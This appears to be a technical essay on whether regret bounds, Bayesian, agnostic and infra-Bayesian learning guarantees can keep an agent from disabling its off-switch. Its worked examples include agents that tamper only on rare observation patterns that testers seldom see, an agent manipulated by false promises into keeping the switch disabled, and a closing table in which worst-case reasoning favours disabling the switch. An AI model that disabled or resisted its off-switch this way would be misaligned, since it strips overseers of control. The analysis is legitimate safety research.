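Matolcsi has a simple example that refutes this hope. An agent has two actions, X and Y. Y lowers its score by 1 each time and X leaves it unchanged, so the agent should always choose X. On each step the agent also sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect its score. Its hypothesis class contains only slot-machine environments, in which the observation depends only on the latest action and chance. The agent's policy is to choose Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to choose X forever after the first deviation.

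If the observations are like flips of a fair coin, the pattern lasts for k flips with probability 1/2^k, so the agent chooses Y on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times. With the worst possible bias, the average is about 2.2. So in any environment in its class, the agent loses at most about 2.2 units on average, however long it runs, which is far better than UCB's bound. But if the observations always alternate, the agent chooses Y forever and loses 1 unit on every step.

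Now suppose Y means keeping the off-switch disabled, and under a new policy the agent starts with X and changes to Y only if its first twenty observations alternate perfectly. In every environment in the class, the chance of such a sequence is at most about one in a million, so a tester who drew environments from the class would almost never see the agent tamper with the switch. But in the alternating world, the agent permanently disables the switch on step 21.

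Random noise in the environment doesn't remove the problem. Matolcsi describes a more tolerant policy that chooses Y if, after n steps, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and no more than √n observations repeat the previous one. After 10,000 steps, this policy allows up to 100 repeats, whereas a fair coin would produce about 5,000.

A larger class prevents this particular failure. Suppose the class contains every environment that has finitely many hidden states and lets the agent get from any state to any other. A machine with two states produces the alternating sequence, so an agent with low regret throughout this class can't keep choosing Y when it sees that sequence. But it can keep choosing Y when it sees a different sequence, such as one that has a 1 on every step whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 on the rest. This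 sequence begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Any machine with finitely many states is very unlikely to produce it for long, so choosing Y in response adds very little regret within the class. Yet the sequence follows an exact rule, and a real environment might well produce it. A still larger class would cover this sequence but leave out some other one.

Matolcsi admits that the example feels contrived, since it is hard to see why training would produce an agent with such a habit. Research into which algorithms training tends to select might one day rule out such agents, but the indirect argument was supposed to work from the regret bound alone.

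### An agent that believes false promises

It might help to require the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward given the agent's starting beliefs, instead of accepting any policy with low regret. If an agent following this policy is certain that its actions don't influence its observations, and assigns a nonzero probability to every finite sequence of observations, it will never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever it observes.

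An agent that might affect its surroundings can't have that certainty, and Matolcsi shows how such an agent can go wrong. The agent again loses 1 unit for choosing Y and nothing for choosing X, but now it also loses 10 units each time it observes a 1. Its choices don't actually affect the observations, and it finds no connection when it experiments for a while. Then it notices that the observations spell out a message in Morse code, saying that it will get a thousand 0s in a row if it chooses Y until step 1,000. It complies but doesn't get the promised 0s. A new message contains an apology for the lie and a promise of ten thousand 0s if it chooses Y until step 10,000.

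Whether the agent complies again depends on its prior. The prior may give a reasonable probability to each hypothesis of the form "messages appear until a certain step, and then the promise comes true", while under all the agent's other hypotheses a long message in Morse code would be an incredible coincidence. Each broken promise then refutes one hypothesis and leaves the next as the best explanation. If the agent thinks a promise has at least an even chance of being true, giving up 1 unit now for 10 units later is worthwhile until the delay becomes too long. By Matolcsi's calculation, that happens after about 18% of the agent's effective lifetime. An agent that cares about roughly the next million steps would choose Y for about 179,000 of them.

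Every promised effect ends after a limited time, so none of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap. The hypothesis class is learnable, and the agent has low regret in every environment in it. Anyone who can send the agent messages might be able to exploit a prior over such hypotheses to make it keep the off-switch disabled.

### What a posterior does when every hypothesis is false

When the hypothesis class contains the true environment, Bayesian learning is hard to improve on. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* reports that some Bayesian predictor can match any other prediction method, up to an extra loss that grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. In this case, a statistician therefore only has to find the right prior.

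A Bayesian learner compares its hypotheses only with one another, however, so it can become certain of a false one. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. If p(x) is the true probability of an observation x, and q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

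D = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

This divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts everything the agent observes, which may have little to do with whether the hypothesis is safe to act on. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, and an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. The first correctly says that cutting a certain wire would be disastrous, but says that it rains on 60% of days. The second says that cutting the wire is harmless and that it rains on 90% of days. Their divergences are about 0.092 and 0.044, so the agent comes to favour the second hypothesis. After 100 days with 80 days of rain, the odds in its favour are 1.5^80 × 0.25^20, or about 111 to 1. After 300 days at the same rate, they are more than a million to one, and the agent is almost certain that cutting the wire is safe, even though it has learned nothing about the wire.

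The posterior may not even settle on the closest hypothesis if the class is large and Berk's conditions fail. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed this in 2017 with simulations of linear regression. Their learner assumed that all its data were equally noisy, but some points had no noise. As it received more data, it moved to increasingly complicated models that predicted worse, even though its class contained a good simple one. To fix this, they proposed making the learner change its beliefs less in response to each data point.

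### Solomonoff induction and partial patterns

The results are more encouraging for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method of predicting sequences. It considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. The true sequence is then outside even this enormous class. A person would soon notice the 0s, but the other bits might contain false predictions of an exception, like the messages in the Morse code example.

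Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction eventually learns to predict the regular bits despite such messages, if it is normalized so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to one. The probability it gives to a 0 on those bits approaches 1. More generally, the normalized version learns to predict any computable pattern within an otherwise arbitrary sequence. The unnormalized version can miss even very simple patterns.

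The theorem covers only patterns without exceptions. If each regular bit were instead 0 with probability 80%, independently of everything else, the predicted probability of a 0 should approach 80%. Matolcsi conjectured this but knew of no proof. The theorem also applies only to a predictor that doesn't act. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that used a similar prior to maximize reward would learn to choose X in every world where its actions have no influence, because the possibility of large future rewards might still lead it to choose something else. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so the theorem is mainly evidence that a predictor with a sufficiently rich hypothesis class can generalize to environments outside that class.

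### The price of an approximate model

If some hypothesis in the class is close to the truth, a regret bound can still apply, with an extra term for the error. It usually has the form

regret ≤ (a sublinear term) + (a constant) × ζ × T,

where ζ is the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the class. For example, ζ might be the largest error that the best available model makes about the reward of any action. The sublinear term comes from having too little data, and the second term from the limits of the class. If no model in the class can distinguish two actions whose rewards differ by 0.01, the agent may lose 0.01 on every step for as long as it runs.

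The constant can be large. Suppose a learner describes each action by d features and predicts its reward as a weighted sum of them, and the best weights are wrong by at most ε for any action. The learner tries d actions, each with a 1 for a different feature and 0 for the rest, and every reward is ε higher than the best weights predict. Fitting these rewards makes each of the learner's weights ε too high. For an action whose features all equal 1/√d, each weight then adds an error of ε/√d, so the learner's prediction is √d·ε higher than that of the best weights. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the difference is 0.1, which is 100 times ε.

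The learner could correct this mistake by trying the action, but a high-dimensional space may contain far too many actions to try. Two directions chosen at random in 10,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.1 and a vast number of others give none. A linear model whose weights point in the direction of the rewarded action can predict that action's reward correctly and is typically wrong by only about 0.001 for the others. But the other actions' rewards don't reveal which action is the rewarded one, so the learner loses 0.1 per step until it happens to try it. In 2020, Simon Du and colleagues, and Tor Lattimore and colleagues, used constructions of this kind to show that an error of about √d·ε can be unavoidable, ignoring logarithmic factors.

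An ordinary classifier can tolerate large errors on a few unusual inputs because they hardly affect its average performance. Maran and Szepesvári (2026) explain in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* that a learner looking for the best action needs accurate predictions at every point. It collects its own data by trying the actions it predicts will be best, and those may be the actions its model is most wrong about.

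Adding features can therefore weaken the guarantee, even with unlimited data. If going from 100 features to 10,000 reduces ε from 0.005 to 0.001, √d·ε doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

### What this does to the limit on tampering

With 10,000 features and ε = 0.001, regret may reach 0.1 per step, or 0.1 × T over T steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering can reduce the agent's total reward by at most T. The R/Δ calculation then limits the chance of tampering to 10% at best, and further learning can't lower that limit. If tampering loses the agent a tenth of its lifetime reward, the calculation gives no limit. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the representation would need an error of at most one in a hundred million for every action, even if tampering lost the agent all its reward.

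A bound that holds with high probability, like the one for UCB, can give a much lower limit for the kinds of tampering that lose the most reward. But it still allows any tampering that loses the agent less than a tenth of its lifetime reward.

The enlargement is sometimes much smaller. Maran and Szepesvári study learners that use kernels, which are measures of similarity between inputs. A kernel in effect gives the learner infinitely many features, so what matters is how many it can use. The earlier bound for learners that choose their own data had a misspecification term of √γ·T·ε, where γ measures how much the learner can find out in T rounds. Under an assumption about how simple the problem is within small regions, they reduce this term to T·ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm divides the input space into regions and fits each one separately, so an error in one region doesn't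 distort predictions in another. If γ is 10,000 and ε is 0.001, regret from misspecification falls from 0.1 per step to 0.001, and the best possible limit on tampering falls from 10% to 0.1%.

The analysis also covers a learner that works from a fixed set of randomly collected data. With a single input and a suitable kernel, the error grows only by a factor of about ln(e + κ/τ), where κ is the kernel's maximum size and τ sets how strongly the learner smooths its data. For κ = 1 and τ = 0.0001, that is about 9, whereas the general bound allows up to 100. But with m inputs the logarithm is raised to the power 2m − 1, so two inputs already give a factor of about 780 at the same setting, which is worse than the general bound. The improvement matters most for problems with very few inputs, and an agent that could find its off-switch would have a great many.

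### Staying close to a reference policy

Another recent bound depends on the square of the error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy, as language models often are during training. In the simplest case, where each round is a separate decision, the misspecification term is a constant times η·ζ²·T, where ζ is the error, T is the number of rounds, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 1, ζ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this is 100 units, ignoring the constant, compared with 10,000 for a term that grows as ζ·T. The bound compares the agent and the benchmark on reward minus penalty, so it doesn't bound lost reward alone. The algorithm also needs ζ as an input, or several guesses at it.

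For an off-switch, the design of the algorithm may be worth more than its regret bound. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(the reference policy's probability) × e^(η × estimated reward),

and it keeps its estimates between 0 and 1. However wrong an estimate is, it can't make an action more than e^η times as likely as under the reference policy. If that policy disables the off-switch one time in a million and η is 1, the agent does so at most 2.7 times in a million. This holds whether or not the truth is in the class, and whether or not tampering lowers the score. It works in much the same way as quantilization and has the same weakness over longer periods. In the version that Hong and colleagues give for tasks with several steps, an estimate covers all the remaining reward. In a ten-step task it can reach 10, so on the first step alone an action can become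 about 22,000 times as likely.

### Competing with the best policy in a class

Agnostic reinforcement learning doesn't assume that any model is even approximately right. The learner only has to come within ε of the best policy in a class Π, such as all the policies that a given neural network can represent.

This benchmark is a problem for the indirect argument because the best policy in the class may itself tamper. Suppose Π contains two policies. One leaves the off-switch alone and earns 0.5 per step. The other is more skilful and would earn 0.9 without tampering, but it disables the switch, which reduces its reward by 0.3 to 0.6. The score therefore penalizes tampering, as the argument requires, but a successful agnostic learner will still choose the policy that tampers because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

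Kosoy and Pathak report that such learners also need far more data than classifiers do, usually an impractical amount. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the theory of binary classification is more or less complete. A class of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, which means there is a limit to how many examples its rules can label in every possible way. A learner that acts also has to explore and allow for the mistakes it may make later.

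A combination lock shows how much harder this can be. Imagine a task with forty steps and two actions at each step, where only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. There are about a trillion sequences, and the class contains one policy for each. Trying one of them reveals nothing about the others, except that it was wrong. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, recall a general result of this kind. In the worst case, the number of runs is at least a constant times

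min(A^H, |Π|, S·A)/ε²,

where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and S the number of states. If all three quantities are around a trillion and ε is 0.1, that means about 100 trillion runs, ignoring the constant. A classifier choosing among a trillion rules would need a few thousand examples for the same ε, because it needs only the logarithm of the number of rules.

Some large classes are much easier. Jia and colleagues define the *spanning capacity* of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies could reach at any one step in any deterministic environment. For example, a class might contain billions of policies, each of which takes a default action except in one particular state, but for a forty-step task its spanning capacity is only 41. If the learner has a simulator that it can set to any state, the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional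 to the spanning capacity.

Jia and colleagues prove that the same does not hold for an agent that has to start every run from the beginning. They construct an environment with 2^(2H) combination locks, and each run puts the agent into one of them at random. In a small fraction of the locks, following the right policy to the end earns a reward with probability 3/4, while deviating from it lowers the chance to 1/2. In all the other locks, the chance is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The agent can't tell from what it sees which kind of lock it is in or whether it has already deviated, so its only clue is the reward at the end.

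With thirty steps there are about 10^18 locks, so even in a million runs the agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing any lock twice. This all but rules out returning to the same lock and changing one action at a time, which could teach it a great deal. It has to test its policies more or less one by one, so the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of policies, up to about 2^(H/3). For a suitable policy class, the number of runs is exponential in H even though the spanning capacity grows much more slowly.

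Computing time is a further obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak note that even for classifiers, many natural problems become computationally intractable once the truth may lie outside the hypothesis class.

Better access to the environment can help. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) consider one learner that can return to any state it has already visited, and another that can start its runs from a varied selection of states, so it doesn't have to find them itself. Neither ability is enough in general, and returning to earlier states is not enough even if the class contains the best possible policy.

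With both abilities, learning becomes feasible in Block MDPs, environments where the agent may see an endless variety of images but each image can come from only one of a limited number of underlying situations. The learner doesn't need to know beforehand how to recognize the situations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a small table imitating the environment, just accurate enough to estimate how well each policy in the class would do. The starting states also have to cover the environment well enough. Developers can arrange all this in a simulator, where they can go back a step if an agent disables a simulated off-switch. The resulting guarantee covers the simulator, and applying it to the real world requires assuming that the two are alike.

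## Infra-Bayesian guarantees

A person who notices that every odd bit of a sequence is 0 can rely on that rule without having any model of the even bits. An ordinary Bayesian learner can't have a hypothesis about only the odd bits, because each of its hypotheses assigns a probability to every observation. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. "Every odd bit is 0" can be true of a world too complicated for the agent to model, so the agent's hypothesis class can include a true partial description of the world without including a complete one.

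### Planning for the worst case

For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. If the observation is a single bit, a credal set is a range of probabilities that the bit is 1, such as 30% to 70%. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions themselves, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which every credal set contains a single distribution.

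On each round, the agent chooses an action, and an imaginary adversary then picks any distribution from that action's credal set. Its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the real world that are hard to model.

Write h(x) for the credal set that hypothesis h gives for action x, and r(x, y) for the reward when the agent chooses x and observes y. Kosoy and Pathak define the value of an action as its expected reward in the worst case, and the value of the hypothesis as the best that any action can guarantee:

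v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from P,

V_h = max over x of v_h(x).

If V\* is the value of the true hypothesis, the regret over T rounds is

R_T = T·V\* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Suppose each round reveals one odd and one even bit, and the agent can bet that either or both bits are 0, winning 1 unit for each correct bet and losing 1 for each wrong one. The hypothesis is that the odd bit is always 0. Betting on the odd bit alone therefore earns 1 unit per round, while betting on both earns 0 in the worst case, because the even bit might be 1. V\*, the highest worst-case payoff per round, is 1, so an agent that earns 950 units in a thousand rounds has a regret of 50.

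If the even bit also happens to be 0 every time, an agent that bets on both earns 2 per round, but the benchmark is still 1. Regret against this benchmark is weaker than the usual kind, as Kosoy acknowledges. But it can be sublinear in some environments where the usual kind can't, such as those that react to all the learner's past actions, because the benchmark is only what the true hypothesis guarantees.

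The benchmark also doesn't have to stay low. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret for all its hypotheses does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the class also contains the hypothesis that both bits are always 0, and that hypothesis is true, the learner will eventually earn about 2 per round.

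Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example in which planning for the worst case helps. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob wins $1.10 if he bets on the right answer and loses $1 if he bets on the wrong one, but he can also decline to bet. He thinks yes and no are equally likely for both questions, so he expects to gain 5 cents by betting. But if he would get either question wrong, Omega asks that one. He wins only if he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average.

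Bob's mistake is to settle on one probability distribution for how Omega chooses. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that includes every way Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Her worst case is a loss whatever she bets, so she declines to bet and gets 0.

### What such an agent can learn

A hypothesis class is learnable if some family of policies brings the regret, as a share of the total, down to zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a short proof for slot machines with credal sets. The learner plays the machine with the best average so far and occasionally tries the others. Suppose one machine guarantees an average of at least 0.6. The adversary can make a worse machine pay well for a while to mislead the learner, but the learner will switch once that machine's average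 falls below 0.6, so the adversary can keep the learner there only by paying it an average of at least 0.6.

Kosoy proved more generally that classes of environments with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. This condition excludes traps. An infra-Bayesian learner, too, fails on the "Heaven or Hell" problem, because ordinary environments also count as hypotheses.

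Learnability alone doesn't bound how long learning takes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which Kosoy first released in 2024, gives a rate for linear problems, in which each hypothesis fixes certain averages and leaves everything else to the adversary. In one example, a city must set its traffic lights. The total number of trips residents make to the beach and the cinema has a stable average, but the split depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. If drivers wait 15 seconds on average on the beach road and 5 on the cinema road, the worst case is that everyone goes to the beach and waits 15 seconds. Lights that make both groups wait 11 seconds have a better worst case.

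Kosoy proves that regret in such problems grows about as √T, the same rate as in ordinary slot-machine problems. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it does depend on the number of unknown parameters and on two quantities that don't appear in ordinary learning theory. One of these measures how close the constraints are to only touching the edge of the set of possible outcomes, where a small error in a constraint can greatly change the worst case.

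These bounds can take a very long time to become informative. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month. Two of the patient's three symptoms respond in ways that depend on five unknown constants, and the adversary controls the third. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after T months is about 4,600 × √T. If each month's reward is between 0 and 1, the bound is larger than the total reward at stake for the first 21 million months. Appel and Kosoy later improved the bound's dependence on the number of parameters, which shortens that period to a few hundred thousand months.

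In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy calls the 2024 result a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impossible amount of data. In that model it did not, though she leaves open whether linear models will have a place in the eventual theory.

### Which problems have a sublinear bound

Appel and Kosoy go beyond linear problems and ask when any learner can achieve a power-law bound, meaning that regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. They use the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. At any point, a learner has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions, and some hypotheses are so close to that estimate that its next actions won't reveal the difference. The coefficient measures how much reward the learner might be losing if one of those hypotheses is true, assuming it chooses its actions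 as well as possible. A parameter ε sets how close a hypothesis has to be.

With credal sets, a vague hypothesis is close to a precise estimate if its credal set nearly contains the estimated distribution, but a precise hypothesis is not close to a vague estimate. Appel and Kosoy also replace the sharp cutoff at ε with a gradual one. They prove that a power-law bound is possible if the new coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner can make estimates whose total error is sublinear. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm has such a bound.

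The theory is less exact about which power of T to expect. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, and we ignore the effect of estimation, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T.

Appel and Kosoy make the estimates with a simulated prediction market. Each bettor represents a hypothesis and bets against the market's odds when they fall outside that hypothesis's credal set. If the odds kept falling outside a true hypothesis's credal set, its bettor would keep making money. This can't go on forever, because the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. For a million hypotheses, the market's total error relative to a true one is at most about 19 with 99% probability, however long the market runs. This is close to what Bayesian updating achieves with ordinary hypotheses.

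An estimate can fit the true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the true hypothesis is that an action gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the action actually gives 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high. The market therefore has an extra, pessimistic bettor that makes money whenever the estimated reward is higher than the reward the agent gets.

The theory also covers multi-step tasks that come in episodes. For the robot with twenty rooms and four possible moves, in episodes of ten moves, the bound is roughly 1,800 × √T over T episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the robot can be sure of at most 1 unit per episode, the bound guarantees nothing until the robot has completed about 3.2 million episodes. Also, nobody knows how to run Appel and Kosoy's algorithm in a reasonable amount of time.

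### A learner that is fast enough to run

Kosoy suspected that linear problems lacked a fast algorithm mainly because nobody had got around to finding one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published the first for problems with infinitely many actions. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds and the size of the problem, and its regret grows about as √T. (With finitely many actions, an older algorithm called Exp3 already achieved both.)

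They begin with a simpler algorithm whose regret grows as T^(2/3). Each action x and outcome y is a list of numbers, and the algorithm joins them into a single vector, (1, x, y). Under the true hypothesis, the average outcome satisfies certain linear equations, so the vector for an action and its average outcome always lies in a particular flat subspace. The learner doesn't know this subspace. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the vectors it currently considers possible, and divides its time into blocks of n rounds:

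1. *Start small.* The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1/√n, too small to contain any outcome for any action.
2. *Choose optimistically.* If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some action, the learner chooses that action. Otherwise, it works out the worst reward for each action among the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and chooses the action whose worst reward is highest.
3. *Repeat.* It takes this action for the whole block and averages the outcomes.
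4. *Update.* If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The choice is optimistic because the ellipsoid initially leaves out most of what the adversary can do, so the worst outcome the agent considers is usually better than the true worst case. If the block's average lies inside the ellipsoid, the agent has received about as much reward as it optimistically estimated, which is at least V\* minus an error of roughly 1/√n per round. Over n rounds, the error adds up to roughly √n.

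If the average lies outside, the agent may have lost up to n units, but it has learned something. Each such block increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n of them. Ignoring logarithms and constants, total regret is at most n + T/√n, and setting n to T^(2/3) makes both terms about T^(2/3). A million rounds would then be split into a hundred blocks of 10,000, and each term would be about 10,000.

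The faster learner ends a block early, as soon as the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with the ellipsoid, and it penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of ignoring them. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound to about 1,000, with the same omissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

The learner may never discover the whole subspace. If the adversary never uses some of its options, the learner doesn't find out about them and doesn't need to, because they haven't affected its reward.

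Kosoy and Pathak also show that small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, meaning no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. In their solvable problem, the possible outcomes form a ball. Replacing the ball with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, makes the problem NP-hard. Yet a simplex is the natural way to represent a finite list of outcomes, such as which symptoms a patient has. Restricting the actions to a shape with flat faces can have the same effect. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another case, an agent that knows the true hypothesis can easily find the best action, but learning is still hard.

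### The first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first infra-Bayesian agent that runs as a program. The agent averages over possibilities when it has probabilities for them, and otherwise keeps them separate and considers the worst. It calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a list, which includes some that choose at random, and follows the policy with the highest.

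A belief in this program is a set of items, each with a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. An item values a reward function f at

λ·E_μ[f] + b.

When an observation rules out some futures, the program adds to b the reward the agent would have received in them. Without this record, the agent might abandon a good plan halfway through, because the worst case that remains can differ from the one it planned for. Updating never creates new corners in the set, so the program only needs to store the corners.

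As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent ordinary probabilities for everything, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. Next, they gave it two slot machines whose payout probabilities could change every round. The first paid 1 unit with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. The agent always played the second, which guarantees an average of 0.4 units per round. At worst it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better machine, while an agent that always plays the first can lose 0.5. But a Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also play the second machine. The Bayesian agents in the comparison did worse because Aryal and colleagues gave some of them priors that favoured the first.

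Another test of the agent used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A transparent box contains $1, and the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has put $10 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10α), so taking one is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. However, it had nothing to learn, because the program gave it both the payoffs and α.

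The last test is the most relevant to safety. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in a risky world the better machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
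| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. But its caution led to high regret when nearly all the worlds were safe. Its median regret was 39.6, and the machines differ by 0.4 per round in a safe world, so it played the worse machine about 99 times. The Bayesian agent played it about once.

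All these problems are stateless. Nothing the agent does in one round changes what it can do in the next, so it can't disable an off-switch and leave it disabled. The agent's regret still grows linearly. Aryal and colleagues are working on problems with several steps.

### The hot stove

An infra-Bayesian agent can also lose the benefit of what it has learned if things go unexpectedly well. In a story by Matolcsi, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which fits its assumption that whatever it can't model will be as bad as possible. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The coin and the sunshine together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so it concludes that they can't be part of a trick. None of its hypotheses explains why an adversary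 would be so generous, so it has no plan for this situation and touches the stove to celebrate.

The regret bound allows the agent to touch the stove every day. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit each day it touches the stove, and its only hypothesis about its other losses is that they total at most 10 units a day. The benchmark is then a loss of 10 units a day. If the other losses are actually 3 units a day, an agent that touches the stove every day loses 4, which is much better than the benchmark.

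The same thing weakens the indirect argument about off-switches. Suppose an agent that doesn't tamper can earn at most G more than the benchmark, because the world is kinder than the worst case, and tampering always loses it at least Δ of what it could have earned. If its regret is at most R, then

Pr(tampering) ≤ (R + G)/Δ.

In the earlier example, where R was 50 and Δ was 1,000, a G of 950 raises the limit from 5% to 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. G is always zero for an ordinary regret bound, because the benchmark is the best the agent could do in its actual environment.

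More detailed hypotheses reduce G. The agent described earlier chooses the worse of two actions, Y, if it sees 1s on exactly the square-free steps. Suppose it loses 1 unit each time it chooses Y and 10 each time it observes a 1. The partial hypothesis that the bit is 0 on every step divisible by 4 or 9 is enough to rule out this habit, even if the agent's class doesn't contain the whole pattern. Under that hypothesis, an adversary can produce a 1 on at most two-thirds of the steps, so the benchmark is a loss of 6.67 units per step. If the adversary produces the square-free pattern instead, the agent loses 6.08 per step from the 1s, which appear on about 61% of the steps, and another 1 from choosing Y. The total of 7.08 is worse than the benchmark by about 0.41 per step, so an agent with this habit can't satisfy a sublinear bound.

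A fairly small class of partial hypotheses might come close enough to every environment an agent is likely to meet. Matolcsi considers this an improvement on the classical theory and the main hope for the infra-Bayesian one. But nobody has described such a class, and Matolcsi doubts that theory alone can establish which environments are likely.

One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses of the form "the stove always burns, and everything else causes a loss of at most z on average", for many values of z. In the example above, the hypothesis with z = 3 would be true, and the agent would have a regret of 1 unit for every day it touched the stove. Matolcsi rejects this remedy because there is no good way to say what period the average covers.

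If the period is fixed, say at a hundred days, every such rule can fail. Good and bad days might come in longer and longer runs, such as one good day, two bad, four good and eight bad. Whatever the period, some bad run will eventually be longer. If the average instead covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to depend on the length of that life, and the class may no longer be learnable. Matolcsi's example is the hypothesis that a stove can burn the agent only about half as many times as there are steps in the agent's life before it starts turning things to gold. The agent would have to spend half its life touching hot stoves to find out whether this is true.

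A commenter replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, as chemists did when they mixed substances to see what would happen. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that good weather shouldn't override what it learned. The commenter accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but expected a natural algorithm to touch it only if doing so was worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

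The commenter then tried to find a stronger requirement, such as that the agent's policy remain optimal when a little random noise is added to the environment. Noise would occasionally produce good luck that the hypothesis doesn't explain, so the agent would need a sensible response to it. But two hypotheses can both be true and have no optimal policy in common, so no agent could always meet the requirement. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be certain that this won't help. By the same reasoning, it may also have to try its off-switch.

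### Worst-case choice and the off-switch

Planning for the worst case sounds like a reason to leave an off-switch alone. Whether it is depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Recall the agent with a hundred minutes to earn 1 unit a minute, which expects 70 units if it leaves its switch alone and 99 if it disables it. Suppose it knows the operator's habits but has no idea what else disabling the switch might do:

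| | No side effects | Wrecks the agent's equipment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Disable it | 99 | 0 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent leaves the switch alone. A Bayesian agent would disable the switch if it thought the chance of no side effects was above about 71%.

Now suppose the agent knows that disabling the switch is safe and that it can do so before anyone reaches the switch, but has no idea when the operator will press it:

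| | Operator never presses it | Operator presses it at once | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable it | 99 | 99 | 99 |

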